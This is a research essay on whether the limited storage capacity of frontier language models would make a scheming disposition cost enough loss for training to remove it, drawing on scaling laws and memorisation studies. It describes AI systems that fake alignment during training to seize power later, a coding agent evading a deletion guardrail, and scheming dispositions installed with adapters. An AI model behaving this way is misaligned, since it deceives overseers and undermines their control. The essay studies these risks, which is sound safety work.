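# Whether Frontier Language Models Are Short Enough of Capacity for a Scheming Disposition to Cost Loss

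## What scheming is and why storing it might cost something

In AI safety research, scheming means doing well in training as a way of gaining power later. The worry, chiefly about large language models, is that a scheming model would pass tests of good conduct without having the motives the tests are meant to detect. Researchers disagree about whether training is likely to produce such models. One argument against expecting them is that a model stores everything it has learned in a limited number of adjustable numbers, so a hidden disposition that uses some of them may displace something useful. The model would then predict a little worse, and training, which favors good prediction, should remove the disposition.

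### The definition

Later work has adopted the definition of scheming in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). Carlsmith starts with AI systems that pretend to be better aligned than they are, where alignment means the safety-relevant side of a system's motives. Some of these systems, which he calls training-gamers, understand how training works and deliberately aim at whatever it scores. A training-gamer may want the score for its own sake, but if it wants the score as a means to power, for itself or for other AI systems, it is a schemer. Carlsmith borrows a toy case of a robot that wants to be at location B in the long run, while training pushes it towards location A. The robot goes to A as long as training could still change its goal, and then goes to B.

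A scheming model must understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the stretch of behaviour that training scores, and conclude that performing well now serves that goal. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is trained by ordinary methods, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, uses the word more broadly for any covert pursuit of misaligned goals, such as a coding agent getting round a guardrail against deleting files. *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a distinction that matters more for storage. Carlsmith's schemer is a training-time schemer. A behavioral schemer is a model that at some point takes substantial action to gain long-term power over its developers,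 whatever it did in training. Training may convince a training-time schemer that it is still being tested, so that it never acts. Conversely, a model that was honest throughout training may pick up a new goal afterwards, for instance from notes that other copies have left in a shared long-term memory. The post's tentative guess is that about 60% of training-time schemers would never become behavioral ones, and that about half of behavioral schemers would not have schemed in training.

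A scheming disposition is whatever in the network makes a model behave well in training as a means to gaining power later, and behave differently when that is to its advantage. One can picture it as a second policy stored beside the behaviour that training rewards. The storage argument applies only to models that scheme during training. A model whose goals change after training never had to carry the disposition through training, and a goal kept in a memory file takes up no room in the network. Even if the argument is correct, it would not reduce the danger from either case.

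### Parameters, loss and the stages of training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Finding good values for them is conceptually the same as fitting a curve through points on a graph, as Hanada explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). A straight line has two parameters, a cubic curve has four, and a large language model may have a trillion.

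The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average over a large body of text, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error on the latest batch of text. A forward pass is one run of the model, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token. It goes through a stack of layers, and each layer passes the next a list of numbers whose length is the number of dimensions.

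Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of general text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning replaces the next-token loss with a reward for the model's own attempts. Carlsmith mostly has reinforcement learning in mind, though he thinks his discussion largely applies to next-token prediction too.

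Developers can also change a model's behaviour with an adapter, a small set of added parameters that they train while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind, LoRA, represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters to train instead of 16.8 million. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) used adapters of this rank to give a large open model a mild scheming disposition without significant loss of capability.

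Finally, many recent models are mixtures of experts. They divide part of each layer into many blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them, so the total number of parameters can be far larger than the number active for any one token.

### The capacity argument in steps

The argument starts from Carlsmith's remark that a simpler algorithm, one that needs fewer parameters, leaves more of them free for earning reward. Applying this to a scheming disposition gives a six-step argument, with each step open to a different kind of test.

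1. *The weights hold a finite amount.* This much is arithmetic, since a fixed number of parameters at a fixed precision can take only so many values. How much a trained network stores in practice is an empirical matter. One can train it on random strings, whose information content is known exactly, and count how much it has memorised.
2. *The disposition needs some of that amount.* The relevant evidence is the smallest change to the weights that installs such a disposition in a model that lacks it. Only the addition counts, because a capable model will know about training, reward and deception anyway.
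3. *The weights are full.* If researchers can delete many parameters, or store them more coarsely, and the loss hardly moves, then there was room to spare.
4. *Something useful is therefore displaced.* To test for displacement, one adds material to the training of a network of fixed size and looks for what it now does worse. The alternative is that the new material reuses machinery already there.
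5. *The loss rises measurably.* The rise has to stand out from the differences between training runs that vary only in their random starting point.
6. *Training selects against the disposition.* Gradient descent must respond to a difference of that size, and must have a path from the network with the disposition to a better one without it. One could install a disposition in networks of several sizes, continue training, and see whether it fades faster where room is scarcer.

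The only undisputed step in the argument is that the weights are finite, and the argument fails if any step does. The last step depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, which is how much room training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the best available reward. His impression is that pretraining allows less slack than reinforcement learning does, which weakens the argument if scheming develops during reinforcement learning.

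The capacity argument also requires a schemer to take up more capacity than a rival, such as an honest model or one that just seeks reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the reward-seeking model as having a simple goal that calls for no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Such a model could behave in training exactly as a schemer does.

### Room, computation and written reasoning

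Scheming might be a burden because it uses computation in the forward pass as well as room in the weights. A schemer has to work out, for example, whether to play along and whether the moment to defect has come. Carlsmith gives a toy calculation in which a network has 1,000 layers and can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of those steps, it uses 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task. He compares this with the saving from a simpler goal, which he estimates at no more than about 0.0001% of the parameters, and concludes that the computation probably matters more. He rightly calls the calculation hazy. A network that did this reasoning in parallel with its other work would lose less.

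Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a schemer could do its planning there. This would use extra tokens, and anyone who read them might discover the scheming, but it would need no extra layers and hardly any weights beyond those that start the planning.

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) treat a model's capacity as having two dimensions that can vary separately, the number of parameters and the computation spent on each example. A mixture of experts adds parameters with almost no extra computation, and generating more tokens adds computation without adding parameters. In their experiments, performance on most kinds of task tracked pretraining loss, regardless of how many experts were inactive. On reading comprehension, though, models with fewer active parameters did worse than denser models with the same loss. Abnar, Shah and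 colleagues suspect that the sparser models had too little computation, but leave the question for further study.

Instead of deriving afresh each time that it should do well in training, a model might store the conclusion. This could save computation, but Carlsmith notes that a stored conclusion takes up space, much as a goal does. The capacity argument is about that space. Computation matters to the argument only where the disposition and the model's ordinary work have to share a layer's dimensions during the same forward pass, because the two could interfere with each other there even if the model had parameters to spare.

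### Two starting positions

Contrary to the capacity argument, Carlsmith's simplicity argument implies that a schemer *saves* parameters. Very many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training may find one that is simpler to store than honesty or helpfulness. He thinks the saving "may be quite small", however, because any capable model has to represent honesty and reward anyway, and turning a concept it already has into a goal may take very few extra parameters. He also grants that a schemer's extra reasoning might need parameters of its own. He therefore leaves the direction of the net effect somewhat open, and he suspects that effects of this kind could easily be outweighed by other choices about training.

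Quintin Pope, who said he had only skimmed the report, replied that counting parameters gives a direct reason to doubt scheming. A schemer has to hold a goal, reason from that goal to the usefulness of doing well in training, work out how to do well, and then do it. A straightforward model needs only the last two steps. Each additional computation requires circuits, and each circuit further constrains the weights, so fewer settings of the weights produce a schemer than produce a model that skips the first two steps. The wide range of goals a schemer could have doesn't change his view. Nobody expects an image generator to begin by drawing a llama internally and then erasing it, even though there are likewise countless llamas it could draw.

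One can answer that working out how to do well in training is itself hard, and that a goal plus general reasoning might be a more compact way to do it than a stored list of what training rewards. Pope anticipates this and replies that general reasoning needs circuits too. It does, but the model may already have them. Pope distinguishes hidden instrumental reasoning from the kind a model learns because its training text is full of people who plan, and this second kind helps the model predict text whether or not it schemes. Scheming would then need extra capacity only to connect that reasoning to a goal of the model's own.

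Pope's objection also falls short of the capacity argument because it does not show that the weights a scheming circuit would occupy were already in use. If they were doing nothing, the circuit would reduce the number of ways to build the network without changing the loss. His point does support the claim that the disposition needs room, and training may favour other networks for that reason even when the loss is the same. He adds that networks should prefer two short circuits side by side to one long circuit with the same number of parameters, because the short ones can shift relative to each other. In a network of 100 layers, an unbroken chain of 20 layers can start in 81 places, while two independent chains of ten can start in 91 places each, giving 8,281 combinations. This may well count against long chains of hidden reasoning, but since both arrangements use the same number of parameters,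 the objection concerns depth, not room.

### Capacity-bound as a matter of degree

Neither writer gives a figure for the room that the extra reasoning would occupy, and without one it is tempting to ask simply whether frontier models are full. The way loss depends on size makes that a poor question. Abnar and colleagues give the usual formula for networks that use all their parameters on every token:

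L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the results of many training runs. The constant e is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The first two terms are the reducible loss. Each doubling of N shrinks the first term by the same fraction, and no finite N brings it to zero. A model is capacity-bound to the extent that its loss would fall if it had more parameters and the same data. By this formula, every model is capacity-bound to some extent, whatever its size.

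Storing something useless raises the loss by roughly the number of parameters it takes up multiplied by the marginal value of a parameter (how much the loss would change with one parameter more or fewer). This increase is above zero for any disposition that takes up parameters without helping prediction, but it may be far too small to matter.

The formula does not show whether all the existing weights are in use. A network might improve with more parameters and still have idle ones, because gradient descent need not make full use of them. Researchers also fit such curves to whole networks of very different sizes, whereas a disposition might take up a tiny fraction of a single network, so applying the curve's slope at that scale is an extrapolation.

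## What one more parameter is worth in loss

Calculating how much one more parameter lowers loss requires values for the constants in the loss formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published the best-known values in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. To learn how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text, they trained over 400 language models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

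### The fitted law

In the notation that has become standard, the formula given earlier is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with D counted in tokens. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every continuation. A/N^α is how much higher the loss of the best possible network with N parameters would be, however much text it is trained on. B/D^β is the loss added because the actual network is trained for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The capacity argument is about A/N^α, which I will call the parameter term.

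Theory for simple two-layer networks suggests that this term should shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slower decline, with α at about 0.34.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated in three ways how best to divide computation between model size and training data. The first was to train models of each size for several lengths of time and note which size reached the lowest loss for each amount of computation. The second was to fix nine computation budgets, vary the model size within each, and find the size with the lowest loss. These two methods find the best size but don't measure how much one more parameter lowers the loss. Measuring that requires the third method, which fits all five constants of the loss formula directly to the final losses.

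The direct fit disagreed with the other two methods. For the computation spent on Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, it favoured a model of 40 billion parameters, while the method based on training curves favoured 67 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They recovered 245 of the data points from the graphics file of a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and dropped five outliers from models that had seen very little text for their size. Their refit gave

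L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fit was wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting software stopped before reaching the best values. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also explains why some confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Justifying them would have taken around 600,000 training runs. With the fit corrected, all three methods agree.

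The correction hardly matters for the capacity argument. The refit significantly changed E and β, but not A and α, which determine the parameter term. At 1 trillion parameters, that term is 0.035 nats with the original constants and 0.032 with the refit ones.

### The value of a single parameter

The marginal value of a parameter is the slope of the loss with respect to N, with the sign reversed:

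−∂L/∂N = αA/N^(α+1)

If a model loses a fraction f of its parameters, N becomes (1 − f)N, and the loss rises by

ΔL = (A/N^α) × [(1 − f)^(−α) − 1]

which for small f is close to αf × A/N^α. With the refitted constants, losing 1% of the parameters therefore raises the parameter term by about 0.35%, whatever the size of the model. The table applies this to dense models, meaning networks that use all their parameters on every token.

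| Parameters | Parameter term (nats) | Value of one parameter (nats) | Cost of losing 1% (nats) | Cost of losing 10% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 1.2 × 10^−10 | 0.0012 | 0.013 |
| 70 billion | 0.0815 | 4.0 × 10^−13 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 1.1 × 10^−14 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Adding one parameter reduces loss about 11,000 times less in a model with 1 trillion parameters than in one with 1 billion. The parameter term in the loss is only 11 times smaller in the larger model, but it is divided among a thousand times as many parameters.

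The effect on loss therefore depends heavily on whether the thing using capacity has a fixed size or grows with the model. Something that always fills 1% of the weights adds about one-eleventh as much loss at 1 trillion parameters as at 1 billion. Something that always fills a million parameters adds about 0.0001 nats in the smaller model and about 0.00000001 in the larger one. Even the 1% adds only about 0.0001 nats at the larger size. The law gives a well-trained model of that size a loss of about 1.88 nats, so the increase is roughly one part in 17,000.

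### The balance between parameters and data

One might object that a model of the best size should have no parameters to spare, since developers choose the size with care and would hardly pay for parameters the model does not need. The law shows how much of this follows from a model being the best size.

Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token on the forward pass, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, costs twice as much again. With C fixed, a larger model has to make do with less text. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

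αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Since α and β are nearly equal, the parameter term and the data term should be nearly equal too. Solving for D gives about 23 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion for 70 billion, and 16 trillion for 1 trillion. The ratios are 23, 18 and 16 tokens per parameter, consistent with the common rule of 20, which comes from the first two methods of Hoffmann and colleagues and from Chinchilla itself. The original faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ratio is still uncertain for large models. At 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit.

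The rule became famous through a comparison of two models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation, but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the refitted law, Gopher has a smaller parameter term than Chinchilla (0.050 nats against 0.082) but a much larger data term (0.132 against 0.075), so its predicted loss is higher. Chinchilla did predict text better on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text used for testing.

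Gopher was far too large for its compute budget, yet by the scaling law, more parameters would still have lowered its loss. So a model isn't necessarily the right size just because more parameters would help. The optimum depends on how much they help relative to more data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows, without assuming any particular formula for the loss, that at the optimum 1% more parameters lowers the loss by exactly as much as 1% more data. A developer stops adding parameters when the same computation would lower the loss more if used to train on more text, and this can happen while both gains are very small. Models with 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters can both be compute-optimal, although 1% more parameters lowers the loss by 0.0012 nats in the first and 0.0001 in the second.

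Compute-optimal training therefore guarantees that the last parameter reduces loss, but it doesn't guarantee the large reduction that the capacity argument requires.

Wasting parameters is not trivial in money terms. At the optimum, a model that wastes 1% of its parameters does about as badly as one trained with 1% less computation. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the cost of 6.5% of the computation used to train Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, at $1.4 million, so 1% would come to about $200,000. A developer might well care about that sum, but it doesn't affect gradient descent, which responds only to the loss.

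### Overtraining

The 20-to-1 ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses. A developer who expects many users also has to pay for running the model, and a small model is cheaper to run. Overtraining means training a model on many more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. According to Czech and colleagues, developers usually overtrain small and medium-sized production models on purpose, but still often train the largest model of a family near the optimum.

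In the Chinchilla law, overtraining a model does not make each parameter more valuable, because D does not appear in αA/N^(α+1). If a model with 1 billion parameters is trained on ten times its optimal amount of text, the data term falls from 0.34 to 0.15 nats and the parameter term stays at 0.36. Limited size then accounts for 71% of the reducible loss instead of 51%, but one more parameter would still reduce the loss by the same amount. Each parameter is worth more in an overtrained model than in a compute-optimal model with the same training budget only because the overtrained model has fewer parameters.

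This independence is an assumption built into the formula, and recent evidence counts against it. Videau and colleagues estimated the slopes of the loss directly from 404 published training runs and found that extra parameters do help more when there is more data. They propose the form

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is the Chinchilla law when k = 1. On two sets of runs they found k between 0.31 and 0.45. For the largest held-out models in their own set, which had 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Working independently, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla law fits poorly at extreme values of N and D, and that the coupled form predicts a held-out model of 1.7 billion parameters better.

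The coupled form slightly raises the value of a parameter in large models. With the constants that Videau and colleagues fitted to their own runs, and 20 tokens per parameter, losing 1% of the parameters raises loss by about 0.0013 nats at 1 billion parameters and 0.0002 at 1 trillion. At 200 tokens per parameter, the increases are about 0.0020 and 0.0004. Between the two sizes, at 20 tokens per parameter, the value of a single parameter falls by a factor of nearly 7,000 instead of 11,000. These figures are rough, since the published constants are rounded and the runs used a different mixture of text. Still, they suggest that the table's entry for 1 trillion parameters could be three or four times too low for a heavily overtrained model, which helps the capacity argument a little.

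### How far to trust the numbers

Rechecks have changed the parameter term little. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those calculated from the networks' stated dimensions. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and none of the five constants changed significantly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for a different body of web text, assuming α and β are equal. With those constants, removing 1% of the parameters raises loss by 0.0012, 0.0003 and 0.0001 nats for the three sizes in the table, the same as before to the precision shown.

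Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what it would take to break the result. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the coefficient A but not the exponent α. This makes it hard to tell from the scaling law whether a network is full. If every model in the study had left half of its parameters idle, the curve would have fitted just as well. Only A would have been different, and there is no independent standard for what A should be.

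Adding the same number to every parameter count caused larger errors, because it distorts the counts of small models more than those of large ones. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters in either direction moved α from 0.20 to 0.48. An error of this kind had already misled the field through a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement with Hoffmann and colleagues to the earlier study's small models and its omission of embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Embeddings make up half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, but very little of it in a very large model.

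Other curves fit the Chinchilla data better than the ordinary scaling law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, nearly halved the error on held-out points by replacing the law with a small neural network. Fitting a separate curve for each model size cut the average squared error about sixfold, though with many more constants to adjust. Those curves show how loss changes with more data at a fixed model size. The capacity argument would need curves showing how loss changes with model size at a fixed amount of data, and the Chinchilla runs include too few models trained on the same amount of text to fit them. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the ordinary law, they got almost the same A and α as Besiroglu and colleagues.

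The exponent may also depend on the training method and data. In small networks of two and four layers, Barkeshli and colleagues found α near 0.5 with a newer scheme for setting initial weights and learning rates, against about 0.35 with the usual one. They call this evidence preliminary. A curve with an exponent of 0.5 that agreed with the table at 1 billion parameters would halve the increase in loss from removing 1% of the parameters at 1 trillion. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) likewise reports an exponent of 0.49 for program text. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in size divides the parameter term by about three, compared with a little over two for the Chinchilla data, so the benefit of adding parameters shrinks faster.

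Nobody knows how much reducible loss is left, either. On code, Farseer, a more flexible law with nine constants, fits slightly better than the Chinchilla law (an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%) and implies that the irreducible loss, E, is zero. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists many other variants. Videau and colleagues also found that E fell almost to zero on one of their data sets, but they decline to conclude that text is perfectly predictable. None of their runs is large enough to show the loss levelling off, so they can't distinguish a constant floor from a term that shrinks slowly.

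The table's most serious weakness is that it relies on extrapolation. A model with 1 trillion parameters is about 60 times larger than the largest one in the fit, and the curve may change shape over that range. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of bending at their highest compute budgets, which suggested that the best models might be even smaller than they had estimated. Statistical error in α is a lesser concern. If the curve is held fixed at 1 billion parameters, changing α by one standard error changes the parameter term at 1 trillion by only about 15%. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. They report no consensus on how far one can safely extend such a curve. Besiroglu and colleagues could also read each loss only to within about 0.01 nats, which is a hundred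 times the predicted increase in loss from removing 1% of the parameters at 1 trillion. The small numbers in the table come from fitting a smooth curve, and no one has measured a difference that small between two models.

The scaling law compares models trained separately from the start, so a model with 990 million parameters has adapted to that size throughout training. Removing 1% of the weights from a trained model with 1 billion parameters could raise loss much more than the law predicts, if those weights were important, or not at all, if they were idle. Which comparison suits a scheming disposition depends on when it appears. If it forms early, the rest of the network can develop around it, and the law is a reasonable guide to the increase in loss. If it forms late, in weights that already hold something useful, the first effect is closer to that of removing weights, though later training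 may repair some of the damage.

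## How many bits a language model's weights can hold

Measuring how much information the weights store is a more direct way to find out how full a network is than fitting a scaling law. Researchers train a network on data whose information content they know exactly, add more data until the amount stored stops growing, and divide the number of bits stored by the number of parameters.

### Counting stored bits

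One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can also compress it, and a text with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. This number is the text's codelength. Suppose a known random process Q produced the text x. Someone with no information about x in particular needs −log₂ Q(x) bits on average to write it down. If a trained model needs fewer, the difference must be information about x that training put into the weights:

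m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) − ℓ(x))

Here ℓ(x) is the codelength under the trained model. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) use strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704 bits. If the trained model can encode a string in 104 bits, it has stored 600 bits about that string.

The sum of m(x) over all the training strings is the total amount stored. With few strings, the network memorises nearly all of them, and the total grows as the experimenter adds more, until at some point it stops growing. The highest total is the network's memorisation capacity, and dividing it by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter. This figure depends on the training method as well as the network. Longer or better training can raise it, so the weights might have held more under a method that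 nobody tried.

### Invented biographies

In the best-known measurement, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024, *Physics of Language Models*) invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote short biographies from varied sentence templates. The attributes other than names have about 2.1 × 10^14 possible combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. With 160 million possible names and 20 million people, names add about 3 bits per person, bringing the total for the whole population to roughly 1 billion bits.

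A network rarely knows every fact with certainty, so the measure subtracts whatever uncertainty is left. For N people and a network with P parameters, the bits per parameter are

R = [N log₂(N₀/e^(p₁)) + N log₂(S₀/e^(p₂))] / P

N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible attribute combinations. The network's average loss per person, in nats, is p₁ on the name and p₂ on the attributes. A network that has learned nothing has p₁ = ln N₀ and p₂ = ln S₀, so R is zero. With perfect knowledge, p₂ is zero and p₁ is ln N, because the best the network can do on names is to guess evenly among the N real people. The formula excludes loss on filler words such as "was born on".

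When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at most slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and never more than 2.3, largely regardless of depth and width. They learned the facts about a population of people almost perfectly if those facts amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. After further training on questions about half of the people, they could use the stored facts to answer questions about the other half.

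Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance of a fact, in any wording, an exposure. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The widely used LLaMA design matched the older GPT-2 design at 1,000 exposures, but at 100, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA.

Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits left capacity unchanged, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An ordinary network stored 1.3 times as much per parameter as a mixture of experts with 32 experts per layer (1.5 times as much at 100 exposures), counting all the mixture's parameters, although the mixture used only 8.8% of them for any one token. A mixture of experts can therefore store nearly as much as its total parameter count suggests. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeats the biography test on networks that run the same layers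 several times and finds about 2 bits per parameter with or without the repetition, so the extra computation adds no capacity.

### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Counting is harder for real text because nobody knows the true process Q that generates it. A model may give a sentence a short code because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned English. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes.

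Let X be the training data, M the trained model and G the true process that generates such data. H(X) is the number of bits it takes to describe X, and H(X | M) is the number it takes for someone who already has M. The model's total information about the data is therefore

H(X) − H(X | M)

Some of this is information about G, such as grammar, spelling and common knowledge. Someone who knew G perfectly would need only H(X | G) bits to describe the data. If the model still saves that person something, it must hold details of this particular dataset. Morris and colleagues call the saving unintended memorisation:

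H(X | G) − H(X | G, M)

Subtracting it from the total leaves generalisation, the part that also helps with text the model has never seen.

One can apply this to a single text by using a strong reference model in place of G, and its probability in place of Q(x) in the earlier formula for m(x). If the reference model encodes a paragraph in 300 bits and the trained model encodes it in 220, the trained model has memorised 80 bits of it. If the trained model encodes it in 320 bits, it has memorised zero bits.

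Random strings have no pattern to learn, so everything a network stores about them is memorisation. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter on such strings. Across the whole study, they trained hundreds of networks with between 500 thousand and 1.5 billion parameters.

As the dataset grows, the networks memorise until they reach capacity. Beyond that point, unintended memorisation of individual texts falls and the networks begin to generalise. Morris and colleagues link the change to grokking, in which a network that has been recalling its training examples starts to solve new ones. The change probably happens because storing a pattern shared by thousands of texts saves far more bits than storing any one of those texts, and capacity is limited. If so, a network trained on much more text than it can hold drops individual texts first, and dropping them raises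 its loss the least.

### Later measurements

Tan and colleagues repeated the random-string test on a network with 2.2 million parameters that had already learned some English. With all its weights trained, the network stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. By then, doubling the training time added only a few per cent. Adapters stored less, between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Adapters on the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, stored about a third less than adapters of the same size on the layers that process each position separately. On two open models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, adapters of the lowest rank stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter.

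Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a network whose frozen weights were random. Once they let the adapter rescale the network's outputs, it stored slightly more than the same adapter on a pretrained network. So an adapter adds its own storage capacity, regardless of what the frozen weights already contain.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter, with a 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.825. The estimate comes from small networks trained to match random four-token inputs to random labels.

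Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, asked instead for the smallest network that can memorise a set of facts without a single error. Their facts are random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France). For one-layer networks and between 45 and 49,920 facts, the smallest sufficient width d follows

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where N is the number of facts. As the number of facts rises 1,100-fold, the width rises only from about 3 to 19. Basareh and colleagues take this as a sign that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates implied.

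The inference is doubtful because the embedding table also grows with the number of people and places in the data, each of which has its own token and therefore its own row. The largest dataset carries about 700,000 bits. The network that memorises it has only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, which would mean 152 bits per parameter. The table adds about 316,000 parameters, and including them lowers the figure to 2.18 bits per parameter. Across the six largest datasets, this figure stays between 2.04 and 2.19 and appears to level off.

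*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer network can store facts with a width proportional to the logarithm of their number. The construction stores the facts in the embeddings. Each subject's embedding holds a sum of vectors for all its attributes, and a small block of other weights picks out the requested attribute.

Another experiment by Basareh and colleagues fits this account. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and reduced the vocabulary 48-fold by using fewer entities and more relations. The network then had to widen from 6 dimensions to 45, because a smaller embedding table left more for the rest of the network to store. Averaged over all parameters, this works out at 2.2 bits each with the largest vocabulary and 1.8 with the smallest.

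A narrower network was enough when half of the facts followed from the other half, as "B is a sibling of A" follows from "A is a sibling of B", but only if the experimenters tuned the training carefully. When they tuned just the learning rate and the batch size, these structured facts needed the same width as random ones.

### Why the figures differ

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range from earlier work at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Song and Ye's result is well outside that range, but their networks had only about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters, and the training discouraged memorisation. It used dropout, which disables random parts of the network at each step, and strong weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights towards zero. The count also covers only one label per example, worth about 7 bits. Song and Ye use the figure to compare their own networks with one another,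 and it is a poor guide to large language models.

The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter is harder to explain. Sentence templates in the biographies don't seem to explain it, because Basareh and colleagues' triples contain no sentences and give nearly the same figure. Too few exposures cannot be the whole reason either, because Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures to each fact, forty times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li. How the studies measure success makes some difference. Basareh and colleagues count only perfect recall, whereas the random-string studies train a network on more than it can hold and add up partial memories. In Tan and colleagues' tests on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, an adapter that stored 93% of 1,600 strings held about 1.9 bits per parameter. With 3,200 strings, it stored only 54% of them but held 2.2 bits per parameter.

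This can't explain Allen-Zhu and Li's result, since their formula also counts partial knowledge. The task may matter, because a network recites a random string in the order it learned it but has to find a fact from a name and a relation. None of these studies ran both tasks on the same networks with the same training, so this is a guess.

Numerical precision affects capacity less than one might expect. With 32-bit weights, Morris and colleagues measured 3.83 bits per parameter, only slightly more than their overall figure. Most of the bits in a weight therefore store nothing these tests can detect, and the theoretical limit of 16 or 32 bits per parameter has little practical relevance.

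With current training methods, language models seem able to store at most about 2 bits per parameter of facts, or 3.6 to 4 bits per parameter of arbitrary strings. Nobody has measured either limit at the scale of frontier models. The largest network in the biography tests had 500 million parameters, so applying the result to a model with 1 trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 2,000. This is less worrying than it sounds because the 2-bit figure stayed constant over the range that Allen-Zhu and Li tested.

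### A trillion parameters and the training text

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters can hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes. If a mixture-of-experts design reduces capacity by a factor of 1.3, the lower end drops to about 1.5 trillion bits.

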